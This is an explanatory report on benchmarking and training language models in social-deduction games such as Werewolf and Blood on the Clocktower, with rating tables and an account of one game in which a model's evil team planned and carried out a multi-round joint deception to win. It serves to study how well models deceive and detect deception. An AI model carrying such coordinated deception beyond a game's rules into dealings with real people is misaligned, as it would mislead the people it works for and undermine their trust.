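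Under the standard rules of Werewolf, the villagers won 73% of 500 games in which copies of Gemini 3 Pro played all eight roles. The seer could reveal its role at once, and the doctor could then protect it every night. To make the game more balanced, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues barred the doctor from protecting itself or protecting anyone two nights running, ruled that tied votes would remove nobody, and rotated who spoke and voted first. The villagers then won 57% of games.

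One evaluation rated eight models over 31,472 games. A model's win rate depends partly on the roles it happens to receive, so the evaluation estimated each model's contribution in each role separately and combined the estimates into one rating, where 0 is break-even.

| Model | Werewolf rating | Poker in Game Arena (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.10% | −15.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.36% | +5.5 |
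| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% | +46.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% | +17.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% | +12.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −5.23% | −19.2 |
| Grok 4 | −5.28% | +27.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% | −94.9 |

The model that did best at Werewolf lost money at poker, and Grok 4, which came third of ten at poker, came second to last at Werewolf. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did badly as Werewolf's seer, who has to share secret knowledge without seeming suspicious. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) presents Werewolf partly as a safe way to test how well models deceive and detect deception.

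The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran a similar test with Blood on the Clocktower, a more complicated relative of Werewolf in which nearly every player has a special power. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes 386 games in which copies of one model formed the good team and copies of another formed the evil team. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, rated about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so it should win 92% of the games between them.

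In one game, GPT-6 Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon, who leads the evil team, claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that learns who might be evil. A teammate whose power did not require it to stay alive privately suggested that the Demon accuse it. The good team executed the teammate, and a good player then used their power to confirm that the teammate had been evil. This made the Demon the most trusted player, and the evil team won.

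Such examples show that the models can plan a joint deception and carry it out over several rounds, but not how often they do so, because Patel chose the most striking games. Each team also consisted of copies of one model, which may understand one another more easily. In Hanabi, programs that scored almost perfectly with their own copies often failed with unfamiliar partners. Game Arena and Patel tested models only against models, so their rankings do not show how the models would do against experienced people.

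Researchers have also trained models for these games. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) describes a 2023 program by Xu and colleagues in which a language model proposed actions and a component trained by reinforcement learning chose among them. The program played about as well as people. A later program applied CFR to Werewolf. Because CFR needs a fixed list of actions, which free conversation lacks, the program worked with a smaller set of abstract strategies. *Triadic Werewolf* itself adds a Jester, who wins by being voted out, because in the ordinary game a model can do well just by judging who looks most suspicious.

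Training on a single game may teach tricks that work only there. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) trains models on Werewolves, Undercover and Insider, then tests them on three games left out of training: Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon. All six games have four to six players and pit a hidden side against a majority. The models learn only from which side won, so no human or language model has to judge whether an argument was persuasive.
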